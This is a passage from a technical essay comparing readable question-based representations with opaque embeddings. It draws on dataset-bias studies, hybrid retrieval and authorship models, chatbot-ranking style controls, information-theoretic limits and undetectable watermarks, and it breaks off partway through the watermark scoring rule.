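Some differences between datasets are much harder to name. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. The collections were YFCC, which contains photos from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain images from the wider web. The network was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they instead drew three "collections" at random from YFCC alone, accuracy on new images stayed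 at about 33%, so the network's success on the real collections wasn't just from memorising pictures.

Twenty participants with a background in machine learning tried the same task and could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. They averaged 45.4% accuracy. The participants mentioned cues such as people and scenery for YFCC and white backgrounds for DataComp. White backgrounds help, but the presence of people helps little because all three collections contain people.

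To find out what the network was using, Zeng, Yin and Liu repeated the experiment in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) with versions of the images that each kept only one kind of information. They trained a new classifier on each version, using a text model for captions.

| Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
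| Image compressed and redrawn by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

A classifier given only an image's average colour was slightly better at identifying which dataset the image came from than people who saw the whole image. YFCC's images are darker on average, which is easy to ask about, but only one of Liu and He's 20 participants seems to have mentioned it.

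Zeng and colleagues also represented images by what are in effect answers to yes/no questions. A recognition network recorded whether each of ImageNet's 1,000 object types was present in an image, and a linear classifier used these answers to predict which of the three collections the image came from. It was right 52.0% of the time, and 52.4% with a different list of objects. Liu and He had fitted a linear classifier to an opaque embedding from a network that was trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and had not been trained on the three collections. That classifier was right 76.2% of the time, about 24 points higher. The difference is approximate because the two studies drew their images separately.

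Much of this gap probably comes from missing questions. The object lists don't cover brightness, backgrounds or layout, and the text model reached 66.1%, which shows that ordinary descriptions contain much more than a list of objects. But that model could also use slight differences in caption wording that a reader might not notice.

The 16-point accuracy gap between captions and original images is harder to interpret. The collections may differ in technical traces, such as those from file compression, that no caption would mention. Liu and He tested this by degrading all the images before training. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring and 75.1% after they added strong noise, so compression traces are unlikely to be the main explanation. The rest of the gap could come from texture or from visible details that the captions left out.

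We also can't assume that the remaining signal is about meaning. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) criticises researchers who treat high accuracy on this task as direct evidence that collections differ in meaning. Even an outline drawing, which contains no object names, may depend on how sharp the original image was.

### Traces of filtering in web text

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes similar fingerprints in the text collections that developers use to train language models. These collections often start from the same web crawls but go through different filters. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), for example, lists filters for web addresses, language, repetition and quality, followed by steps that remove duplicates and reformat personal information.

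A filter is hard to detect by reading because the evidence is in which pages are missing. Suppose collection A drops every page with too many short lines, while collection B doesn't apply this rule and 10% of its pages would fail it. A page that fails must come from B, but a page that passes could come from either. If we guess A for every page that passes and B for every page that fails, we are right for all of A's pages and 10% of B's, or 55% overall with equal numbers of pages from each.

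Suppose A has ten such rules, and each would independently remove 10% of B's pages. Only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of B's pages pass all ten. Checking all ten rules identifies the source about 83% of the time, although checking any one rule is barely better than guessing.

In this case we could get the questions from the documentation by turning each of the ten rules into a yes/no question, which a program can answer exactly. With only the pages, we would have to guess both the rules and their thresholds.

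### Race in medical images

Documentation helps less when nobody knows what produces the signal. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from several types of medical image with high accuracy, even when the images are corrupted, cropped or noisy. Clinical experts can't do this, and they know of no obvious sign of race in such images.

"Is this patient Black?" is a clear question with a recorded answer, but a radiologist can't answer it from the image, and a network gives an answer without a visible reason. The study considered body build and patterns of disease as possible explanations.

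The signal could also come partly from how hospitals made the images. Suppose one hospital treats mostly Black patients and its scanner produces slightly brighter images. A network trained on images from several hospitals could then use brightness to predict race. Researchers could test for this by checking how well the network predicts race among patients scanned on the same machine with the same settings. If its predictions were much less accurate there, "Which machine made this image?" would be a useful question, even though it isn't about the patient's body.

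The study warns that if a network used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists couldn't tell from the images. But a hospital that records race could compare the network's error rates across racial groups, which could reveal the harm even if nobody found the visual cue.

### When the wording of a test gives away the answers

An October 2026 audit found an artifact in the wording of test questions. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) test whether an AI agent with long-term memory can tell, from a summary of its memory, that it holds an outdated record it must not use, such as a plan for a hike that the user later cancelled. The wording of a question shouldn't reveal whether such a record exists.

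To check this, the researchers trained a classifier on only the words in the questions, giving rarer words more weight. It had an AUC of 0.797 on 84 questions. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, read the same questions without the memory summary and had an AUC of 0.480, indistinguishable from guessing.

This comparison favours the word classifier, because it learned from labelled examples and the language model didn't. The language model also had to judge whether an outdated record existed, rather than look for suspicious wording. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.699 from the questions alone, so a model can pick up some of the signal without training on the labels.

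The artifact came from how the researchers built the test. They used eight recipes for writing questions, and six of the recipes each produced only one label. For example, all 13 questions about "selective forgetting" involved a forbidden record, and none of the 21 about stable facts of identity did. Predicting the label from the recipe alone gives an AUC of 0.974, well above the word classifier's. So a person who knew the recipes could have written a few readable questions that predicted the label better than hundreds of word weights.

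Mullick and Tüzün first suspected a difference in authorship, because many negative questions came from templates while the positive ones were written individually. They made another 36 questions in a single style and balanced the labels within each question type. The word classifier's AUC fell to 0.347, but with so few questions the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.54, which includes chance.

Their main remedy is to ask each question about three versions of the same memory that differ in one record, so the correct answer changes while the wording stays the same. A reader that sees only the question must then score exactly 0.5, whatever clues the wording contains, so nobody has to identify the artifact.

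### Having a model propose the questions

When nobody knows how a dataset was made, a language model can compare two sets of texts and suggest differences. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, do this in two steps:

1. A version of GPT-3 reads samples from both sets and completes a sentence about the difference between them, for example with "is military-related".
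2. A second model checks each proposed description against a larger sample, and the system ranks the descriptions by how much more often they are true of one set than of the other.

On 54 pairs of text sets, a medium-sized GPT-3 without extra training or ranking produced a description similar to a human one only 7% of the time. With both, it did so 61% of the time, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76%.

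A follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), also tells the model what the user wants to learn. The model proposes differences from half of the texts, leaving the other half for checking them. Stating the goal made the model's proposals relevant 31% more often.

A true and relevant description may still recover little of a classifier's accuracy. If a description is true of a share a of one set and a smaller share b of the other, and the sets are equally large, using it to guess a text's source gives an accuracy of

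1/2 + (a − b)/2

A description that fits 30% of one set and 10% of the other therefore identifies the correct set only 60% of the time. Combining many such descriptions could raise that accuracy, but a model that reads a few hundred examples will tend to miss weak cues like those in the earlier translation example.

Zeng and colleagues provide a rough measure of this loss for image captions. They gave GPT-4o 120 labelled captions from each of the three collections and asked it to classify new ones. It was right 52.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the text model they had trained on captions. Its improvement over guessing was about 60% of the trained model's. But GPT-4o had examples to compare the captions with, and it might have done worse with only written descriptions.

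They also had GPT-4o describe the collections. It looked for two patterns per collection in each of ten samples, then condensed the results into five points. According to these summaries, YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds. Another model then answered yes/no questions about five of the patterns for individual images, and its answers differed between the collections as expected. This confirms the descriptions, but the researchers don't report how well the five answers together would identify an image's source.

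HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced, starts from an opaque embedding instead of asking a model to compare samples. Suppose we want to know why some headlines get more clicks:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active features, converts every headline's embedding into a list of mostly inactive features.
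2. A statistical method such as the lasso selects a small number of features that predict clicks.
3. For each selected feature, a language model compares headlines that activate it strongly with headlines that don't activate it at all. It then describes the difference, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

The second step uses the labels to find predictive differences, so the language model only has to name them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an improvement of at least 0.06 in F1 over other methods on artificial datasets with known answers. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right hypotheses without adding wrong ones. It doesn't measure how much of a classifier's accuracy those hypotheses recover.

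Replacing a feature with a description will probably lose some accuracy, because the yes/no answers won't match the feature perfectly. The earlier answerer that was wrong about a random 20% of texts recovered only 36% of a feature's variance. If the answers here recover the same share, and the feature explains 25% of the variance in clicks, the answers will explain only 9%.

Sparse features can nevertheless lead to questions that few people would think to ask. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to compare the outputs of different language models. Responses from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained corrupted characters 35 percentage points more often than those from a Qwen model. "Does the text contain corrupted characters?" is easy to answer but would probably not appear on a list of questions about meaning. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse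 Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding unknown concepts like this one, even if other methods are better at working with known concepts.

The search can also account for known artifacts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step to select features that predict the target after controlling for variables the researcher specifies. For the inference data, we could specify sentence length and negation, and the method would then look for clues those two don't explain.

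## Does adding surface statistics to the questions close the gap?

Once we know that a surface statistic such as sentence length predicts a target, a program can compute the statistic exactly instead of a language model answering questions about it. The readout can then use the statistic alongside the answers to other questions. This is one kind of hybrid representation. Another keeps the readable features but adds a neural network that corrects the predictions made from them.

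### Joining word matching to the questions

Benara and colleagues tried the first kind on a small search task. They took 4,000 search queries from the public MS MARCO collection, along with the 5,210 documents that answer them. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 yes/no questions, such as whether a query relates to a specific timeframe, and LLaMA-3 8B answered them for every query and document. The researchers used a quarter of the queries to learn a weight for each question. For the remaining queries, they ranked the documents by how similar their weighted answers were to the query's.

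They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the method's score is the average over all queries.

| Representation | Mean reciprocal rank | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.37 | 27,677 |
| Questions | 0.45 | 2,000 |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 27,677 |
| BM25 and questions | 0.80 | 29,677 |

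BM25, the word-matching method that beat every question set in the earlier retrieval tests, adds up a score for each query word t that occurs in a document. In its usual form, the score is

idf(t) × f(k + 1) / [f + k(1 − b + bL/M)]

Here f is how often the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, M is the average length, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor measures rarity. If n of the N documents contain the word, a common version is

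idf(t) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

Suppose someone searches for "how long do tortoise eggs take to hatch", and 2 of the 5,210 documents contain "tortoise" while 2,000 contain "take". The rarity factor is 7.6 for "tortoise" and 0.96 for "take". In a document of average length, the second factor is 1 for a single occurrence, about 1.4 for two and never more than 2.2. A document that repeats "take" a hundred times gets at most 2.1 points for it, while a document that mentions "tortoise" once gets 7.6.

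Plain word counts also record exactly which words occur, and they use the same number of entries as BM25, but they score lower than the questions do. Most of BM25's advantage must therefore come from how it weights words, and probably from giving rare words more weight, since common words like "the" and "to" otherwise dominate the comparison. A word's rarity depends on the corpus, and quantities like that are hard to phrase as questions.

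Adding the questions to BM25 still raises the score by 0.03, which the researchers describe as small but significant. The questions may help when a query and its answer use different words, such as "car" and "automobile", which BM25 treats as unrelated. But adding BM25 to the questions raises the score by far more, 0.35. GPT-4 wrote the questions from its general knowledge of search queries, so questions based on these particular documents might have contributed more.

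This hybrid is still fairly easy to interpret. It has nearly 30,000 entries, but a query contains only a few words, and a person can see which of them appear in the document and how rare each one is. The 2,000 answers are harder to check than the word matches.

### Joining sound and grammar to the questions

Shimizu and colleagues took the same approach to their electrode recordings of people listening to a podcast. They combined the answers to their 56 questions with the features of sound, phonetics and grammar, and compared the result with three speech models, Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, which are neural networks that represent audio as opaque vectors.

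The researchers fitted all the families together with banded ridge regression, the method that the reviewer of the 35-question model suggested. It chooses the weights that minimise

‖y − Σᵢ Xᵢβᵢ‖² + Σᵢ αᵢ‖βᵢ‖²

where y is the recorded activity, Xᵢ holds the features of family i, βᵢ holds their weights and αᵢ is that family's own penalty.

The readable features predicted the recordings with an average correlation of 0.079, compared with 0.069 to 0.073 for the speech models. Combining the two raised the correlation to about 0.082, only about 0.003 more than the readable features alone. The readable features accounted for nearly all of the brain activity that the early layers of the speech models could predict, and for most of what the later layers could. A statistically significant part remained unexplained.

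The question answers made their largest unique contribution in part of Broca's area that earlier studies had linked to word meaning. The speech models captured only about 40% of this contribution. The readable features performed especially well relative to the speech models in regions that process basic properties of sound.

The answers may also reflect speech rate, because the researchers added them up over all the words in each half-second. The totals therefore tend to rise when someone speaks faster, whatever the questions ask. But the grammar features also count the words, so this shouldn't inflate the questions' unique contribution.

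The opaque models in this comparison were models of audio, so the result doesn't show that a readable list can replace a text embedding. The model that combined sound features with the 35 questions only roughly matched an old text model on the same recordings. The study also used only one 30-minute podcast.

Some of the features are readable only in a loose sense. The sound spectrum in each half-second consists of 672 numbers, one for each of 32 frequency bands at 21 moments. The researchers compressed these numbers into a smaller set of mixtures of them. We know exactly how a program computed each mixture, but a person would learn little from being told that one equals 1.4.

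### Adding a learned correction

In the earlier authorship tests, Gram2vec, which counts grammatical habits, scored about 0.2 lower in AUC than the neural network LUAR. Zeng and colleagues therefore kept Gram2vec and trained a network to correct its mistakes, a method they call residualized similarity.

Let s be the cosine similarity between the Gram2vec vectors of two texts, and let y be 1 if the texts have the same author and −1 if they don't. The network learns to predict the error

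r = y − s

For a new pair of texts, the system adds the predicted error r̂ to the original similarity:

final score = s + r̂

In one of the study's examples, both texts are fan fiction by the same author. Gram2vec gives them a similarity of 0.20, below the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.5, so it would wrongly attribute them to different authors. The network adds 0.82, bringing the final score to 1.02, which correctly indicates a single author. The system also lists the most unusual habits the texts share. Both often use the passive ("it was connected", "it was created"), both put punctuation directly after prepositions ("up!", "out."), and neither contains a comma.

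The table shows the AUC for each method on four datasets, using LUAR or its Russian version as the neural network.

| Dataset | Gram2vec | LUAR | Gram2vec with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Pikabu (Russian comments) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The hybrid is almost as accurate as LUAR in English and slightly more accurate in Russian. But a forensic linguist would also want to know how much of a verdict comes from habits that can be traced to the text. Zeng and colleagues measure this with a score called interpretability confidence. When the verdict is "same author", it is

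(1 + s) / (1 + s + |r̂|)

and when the verdict is "different authors", 1 − s replaces 1 + s. For the fan fiction pair, it is 1.20 / (1.20 + 0.82) = 0.59. The average on Reddit is 0.65.

These numbers don't prove that the readable features mostly determined the verdicts, although they seem to. In the fan fiction example, Gram2vec pointed to the wrong verdict and the network reversed it, yet Gram2vec still gets 59% of the credit. This happens because the formula measures Gram2vec's contribution from −1, the lowest possible similarity. A useless program that gave every pair of texts a similarity of 0 would score at least 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 on any verdict, because the network's correction can't exceed 1 in size. That makes an average of 0.65 much less impressive.

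The score also can't show what the network used, which a court would want to know. Both passages have characters from the *Kingdom Hearts* video games and involve something mysterious in a mirror or glass, so the correction of 0.82 could reflect the author's style, the shared characters or the shared plot.

### When the opaque part takes over

Zeng and colleagues intend the correction to be small when Gram2vec is right and large only when it is wrong. The training goal doesn't ensure this. The network minimises the squared error of r̂, so its ideal output is its best estimate of y − s. It reads the same texts as Gram2vec and also receives Gram2vec's features in training, so it can learn to anticipate s. If ŷ is its own best estimate of y, the ideal correction is ŷ − s, and

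s + (ŷ − s) = ŷ

In that ideal case, the readable score cancels out and the hybrid gives the same verdict as the network alone, except where the limit on the correction's size prevents this.

Two of the study's results fit this explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced Gram2vec with ELFEN, the second feature program from the earlier comparison. ELFEN alone was less accurate than Gram2vec on Reddit (0.59 against 0.63) and fan fiction (0.66 against 0.69), but the two corrected versions were within 0.01 of each other on all three English datasets. In the second, combining the two programs produced the best readable features, but the corrected version was no better on any dataset and slightly worse on two. Zeng and colleagues take the first result as a sign that their method is robust. It also suggests that the network supplies most of the accuracy and that the readable part is replaceable.

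The correction also transfers poorly. It improved on Gram2vec by an average of 0.18 when trained and tested on the same English dataset, but by only about 0.05 when trained on one English dataset and tested on another. A correction trained on English Reddit comments made the result on Russian comments worse (0.62, against 0.65 for Gram2vec alone). So much of what the network learns seems to be specific to one kind of writing, perhaps including its usual topics.

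Concept bottleneck models have the same problem, since a list of concepts is rarely complete. Many researchers therefore add a side channel, an opaque vector that carries information directly from the input to the final prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classes these channels as a form of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that a model that relies too heavily on side channels becomes equivalent to one trained without concepts.

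*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the side channel is a single number that already encodes the label and the readout is linear. Anyone can inspect the readout's weights and see how it reaches its prediction, but the prediction doesn't use the concepts. A readable formula is therefore not enough to make a model interpretable if one of the formula's inputs is opaque.

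They propose a more direct test than interpretability confidence. It replaces each input's side channel with the average over the training data, then counts how many predictions stay the same:

independence score = share of predictions that don't change

A score of 1 means the side channel never affects the verdict. For 1,000 test inputs, the method's formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points (the paper's example has 2). This score needs a baseline too, because two unrelated classifiers that each output yes half the time agree on half of all inputs.

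We could test residualized similarity in the same way by giving every pair of texts the average correction. Setting the correction to zero would be an unfair test of Gram2vec, because its similarities tend to be low and a threshold of 0.5 might reject nearly every pair.

Debot and Marra also add a penalty in training for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. A simple version for authorship shows what such a penalty does. If we add λr̂² to the squared error, the ideal correction shrinks to (ŷ − s) / (1 + λ), and the final score becomes

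(ŷ + λs) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0, the readable score cancels out as before. With λ = 1, it counts as much as the network's estimate, and with a large λ, it almost entirely determines the result. The penalty lets us choose how much accuracy to give up. Debot and Marra report that models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on side channels, and that their penalty substantially reduces this dependence.

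A side channel can also grow because the readout is too simple. If the target is whether exactly one of two answers is yes, no weighted sum of the answers can express it, so a linear readout must rely on the side channel. We should let the readout combine pairs of answers before we add anything opaque.

### Using surface features as controls

Sometimes we add surface features to remove their influence. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site's ranking is meant to reflect answer quality, but people may also vote for answers because they are long or neatly formatted.

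Arena-style rankings often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference. A style control adds another term:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γx)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two chatbots, x is the difference in style between their answers (in length, for example), and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts a number into a probability.

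Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If A's longer answers contribute 0.5 to that total, then a − b is −0.09. With equally long answers, A would win only about 48% of votes and rank below B. The model can estimate γ because the same chatbot's answers vary in length, and we can see how its chances of winning change with length.

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, reports that the site's ranking changed after controlling for length and for Markdown, the code that produces headings, lists and bold text. LMSYS says this explains why GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high and Claude so low, which implies that GPT-4o-mini fell and Claude rose under the control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that controls for length, Markdown and loading time.

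*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) measures the effect of such a control on an automatic benchmark, in which a language model judges the answers. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the difference in length and other features, then set the length difference to zero. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. In a list of 20 chatbots, that would reduce the typical disagreement between the two rankings from about 2 places to about 1.2. LMSYS had not yet added its own control to Chatbot Arena, so the human ranking still rewarded length. The benchmark probably moved closer to it because the automatic judge had been more biased towards long answers than people were.

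Controls can remove too much. A long answer may win because it is more complete, and a control for length would then take away credit the chatbot deserves. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the Chatbot Arena controls to the number of emojis and to sentiment, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The organisation, now called Arena, cautions that positive sentiment may go along with better answers, so the adjustment can't fully separate the two. Some correction still seems necessary, because raters in *Style Over Substance* (2025) preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

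The same kind of control could test whether the question about technical terminology predicts brain activity only because technical words are rare. If we add word frequency to the regression and the question's weight falls to nearly zero, the question was probably a proxy for word rarity. If the weight hardly changes, the brain may be responding to something about technical language other than rarity.

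### How much of each gap closed?

Benara and colleagues didn't include an opaque embedding in their retrieval test, but the earlier tests on six datasets allow a rough estimate. In those tests, the best question set scored 31.6, BM25 43.2 and the opaque embedding AnglE 56.2. A hybrid that did no better than BM25 alone would close 11.6 of the 24.6 points between the best question set and AnglE, or about half the gap. If the questions added a little to BM25, as they did on MS MARCO, the hybrid would close somewhat more.

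| Task | What researchers added | Share of the gap closed | Can a person read the addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | BM25 | About half or more (estimate) | Yes |
| Brain activity during speech | Sound, phonetics and grammar | All | Partly |
| Authorship in English | ELFEN's features | 0–15% | Mostly |
| Authorship in English | A neural correction | 81–95% | No |

The authorship rows start from Gram2vec's features rather than from question answers. They show that surface statistics aren't a general remedy, even in a task where surface habits matter a lot. Rare words were an obvious addition for retrieval, as speech sounds were for listening, and programs could compute both. For authorship, the missing signal could lie in habits that neither program counts, in the subject matter, or in the weights a fitted readout would give the existing features.

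## Does everything become askable if questions may be arbitrarily specific or written as programs?

Two feature programs did not close most of the authorship gap, but we could always add more, because the definition of a question-defined representation doesn't limit how many questions we use or how specific they are.

### Questions that copy the embedding

A computer can calculate any embedding, so a program can compute every yes/no fact about one, and we can quote that program in a question. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 entries, and a computer stores each as a 16-bit whole number. We can then write 16,384 questions of the form "Is the third binary digit of entry 212 a 1?" If b₀ is the answer for the last digit of an entry, b₁ the answer for the digit before it and so on, the entry equals

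b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 32,768b₁₅

A linear readout that gives this entry a weight of θ can instead give the answers weights of θ, 2θ, 4θ and so on, and make exactly the same prediction. If these questions are on the list and large weights aren't penalized, a linear readout can predict as well from the answers as from the embedding. Even a single question would be enough if it included all the weights of a trained classifier and asked whether that classifier outputs "yes" for the text.

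In this sense, everything an embedding captures is askable. But the 16,384 answers are just the embedding written in binary, and a person learns as little from them as from the value 0.37 in position 212. If such questions count, every embedding is a question-defined representation, and the term no longer distinguishes some embeddings from others.

### Stating, finding, answering and understanding

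We want more from a question than a grammatical sentence with a question mark. There are four separate demands:

- Someone can state the question, in English or in code.
- Someone can find it among all the possible questions, with the time and data they have.
- An answerer can answer it reliably at a reasonable cost.
- A person can understand it well enough to predict or check its answers on new texts.

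All the questions in this table can be stated, but most of them fail one of the other demands.

| Question | Can we find it? | Can we answer it? | Can we understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention money? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the text contain more than 12 r's? | Yes | With a program, but often not with a language model in one step | Yes |
| Are over 30% of the page's lines too short for this web filter? | Only with the filter's documentation | With a program | Yes |
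| Is the third binary digit of entry 212 a 1? | Yes | With a program | No |

Some questions are easy to state and understand but impossible to answer in general. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly answer "Does the program printed in this text ever stop running?" for every text, so no embedding can contain all the answers either.

Writing out intermediate steps helps language models answer, and Boman cites theoretical work in which it extends what they can compute at all.

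A person can also answer a question without understanding it. Someone with a pencil could get the right answer by following a quoted network's arithmetic exactly, with no idea what the answer was about. A network with a billion weights does about two billion multiplications and additions per token, so at one operation per second each token would take about 63 years.

### Counting short questions

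We can show by counting that short questions cover only a tiny share of possible features. Suppose every text is 10 bits long. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such texts. A yes/no feature assigns an answer to each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ features. The number of questions of at most 100 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1

If each question has one fixed meaning, these questions can express fewer than one in 2⁹²³ of the features. Fewer than one feature in a thousand can be expressed by a question shorter than 1,014 bits, so for nearly all features, the shortest question is about as long as the full list of 1,024 answers.

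Allowing approximate answers doesn't help much. By a standard bound on coin flips, the probability that a given question matches a random feature on at least 70% of the texts is at most e^(−81.9). Multiplying this by the number of short questions shows that the probability that any of them matches this well is less than 1 in 100,000. So for almost every feature, each short question is wrong on more than 30% of the texts.

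A long list of questions does escape this limit. If we asked one question for each of the 1,024 texts, such as "Is the text 0110100101?", a linear readout could express any feature. But it would work as a lookup table, so it would have to be trained on the label of every text and couldn't predict the label of a new one.

The counting argument applies to embeddings too. A network with a billion 16-bit weights is itself a description of 16 billion bits, and there are already about 1.1 trillion texts of 40 bits. The network therefore misses nearly all of the features of such texts, just as short questions do. Its advantage is that it can express features whose descriptions are millions of times longer than a sentence. (A 60-character question takes 480 bits in a standard encoding.)

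Real tasks also don't have to resemble random features. A random feature has no pattern, so nobody could predict its value for an unseen text. If a classifier does well on new texts, the target has some regularity that is simpler than a list of answers. That regularity might fit in a sentence, such as "the text mentions money", or it might take most of a network's weights to describe, and we can't tell which by counting.

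The number of questions also limits how much information a list of answers can hold. The short version of QA-Emb asks 29 yes/no questions, so its answers carry at most 29 bits about a text, or less if most of them are "no". If each answer were "yes" for only 5% of texts, it would carry at most 0.29 bits, and all 29 together would carry at most 8.3. That is plenty for predicting a yes/no label, which requires only one bit. But picking out one article from a collection of 8.8 million takes about 23 bits, so a list limited to 8.3 bits couldn't do it, however good the questions were.

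### Can answers contain more information than an embedding?

Information theorists measure what X tells us about a target Y with the mutual information I(Y; X), the average reduction in uncertainty about Y, in bits, from learning X. According to the data-processing inequality, computation can't increase it. If an answerer computes the answers W from the text X alone, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(Y; X)

General knowledge doesn't let an answerer exceed this limit, because that knowledge is the same for every text. An answerer could exceed the limit by looking up the author online, but only because it would then have a second source of information about that particular text.

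The same inequality applies to an embedding Z, since a network computes Z from the text. But the inequality doesn't determine whether W or Z contains more information about a target. If Z records only whether a text mentions money and W records only whether it mentions water, each can be perfect for one target and useless for another.

The answers W and the embedding Z can be ranked by how much information they carry about the target Y only if one is computed from the other. Oda and colleagues and Sun and colleagues compute their answers from an opaque embedding, so in their systems the answers carry no more information about Y than the embedding does (I(Y; W) ≤ I(Y; Z)). Even so, a simple readout might predict Y better from the answers.

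### Usable information

Suppose two independent entries of an embedding are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is whether they match. The entries determine the target completely, so their mutual information with it is one bit. But a linear readout can't compute the target from the entries, as in the earlier example of exactly one "yes" out of two answers. Adding the answer to "Do the two entries match?" as an input provides no new information, but it lets the readout predict the target perfectly.

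*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* makes this difference precise. Recall that H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss when readouts in a family V predict Y from X. The usable information is how much X improves on having no input, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If half of all messages are spam, the best guess without reading them has a loss of one bit. If the best linear readout of the answers has a loss of 0.6 bits, the answers contain 0.4 bits of usable information for that readout. When V includes every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For linear readouts that predict a number with errors of a fixed spread, usable information is proportional to R².

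Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Poesia and Sampaio (2025) give an example from chess in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*. A list of the pieces on all 64 squares records the whole arrangement of the board. They fitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to this list for 200,000 positions, but its predictions correlated at only 0.31 with the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong chess program. They then had language models write programs that compute features of the board, such as the total value of each side's pieces. Using these features as input raised the correlation to as much as 0.81. The programs used only the board, so they made its information easier to use without adding any.

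Usable information is defined by the best readout in the family. In practice we have to fit a readout to a limited number of texts, and this can favour questions. *A Theory of Usable Information* bounds the error from measuring usable information on a sample. The bound is larger for families that can easily fit random noise, and it typically halves when the sample is four times as large.

A short list of questions has the advantage of fewer weights to fit, as in the comparison of 35 questions with LLaMA. If n is much larger than p and there is no penalty on large weights, fitting p weights to n texts adds about 0.72p/n bits to the loss on new texts. Suppose an embedding has 200 entries and 0.5 bits of usable information, while the answers to 20 questions have only 0.4 bits.

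| Training texts | Embedding | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.49 bits | 0.40 bits |

The questions are better up to about 1,300 texts, and the embedding is better after that. Width matters less when we cap the total size of the weights, because the bound for linear readouts in *A Theory of Usable Information* then depends on the norm of the input vectors, not their number of entries.

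The chess results fit this pattern. Forests trained on 200,000 positions, using the best features written as programs, predicted Stockfish's evaluations slightly better than a neural network that Poesia and Sampaio trained on 50 million. The best of these forests also chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, 33.5% compared with 30.3%. But an earlier network trained on 500 million positions chose it 58.5% of the time, and Poesia and Sampaio saw almost no benefit from giving their forests more than 200,000. Calling this learning from little data is also a little misleading, because the language models that wrote the features had already been trained on a great deal of text about chess.

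### A signal that nobody can find without a key

Watermarks are a good test of the claim that everything is askable, because their makers know exactly what the signal is. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program D without the key can tell the watermarked model from the normal one:

|P(D outputs 1 for the normal model) − P(D outputs 1 for the watermarked model)| ≤ a negligible amount

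"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. D may send any prompts.

The watermark of Christ and colleagues treats a text as a string of bits. For each bit, a program uses the key to generate a random-looking number u between 0 and 1. If the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, the program writes a 1 when u ≤ p and a 0 otherwise. Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the bit is still 1 with probability p.

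Someone with the key can recompute every u and score each bit:

- ln(1/u) if the bit is 1
- ln(1/(1 − u)) if the bit is 0

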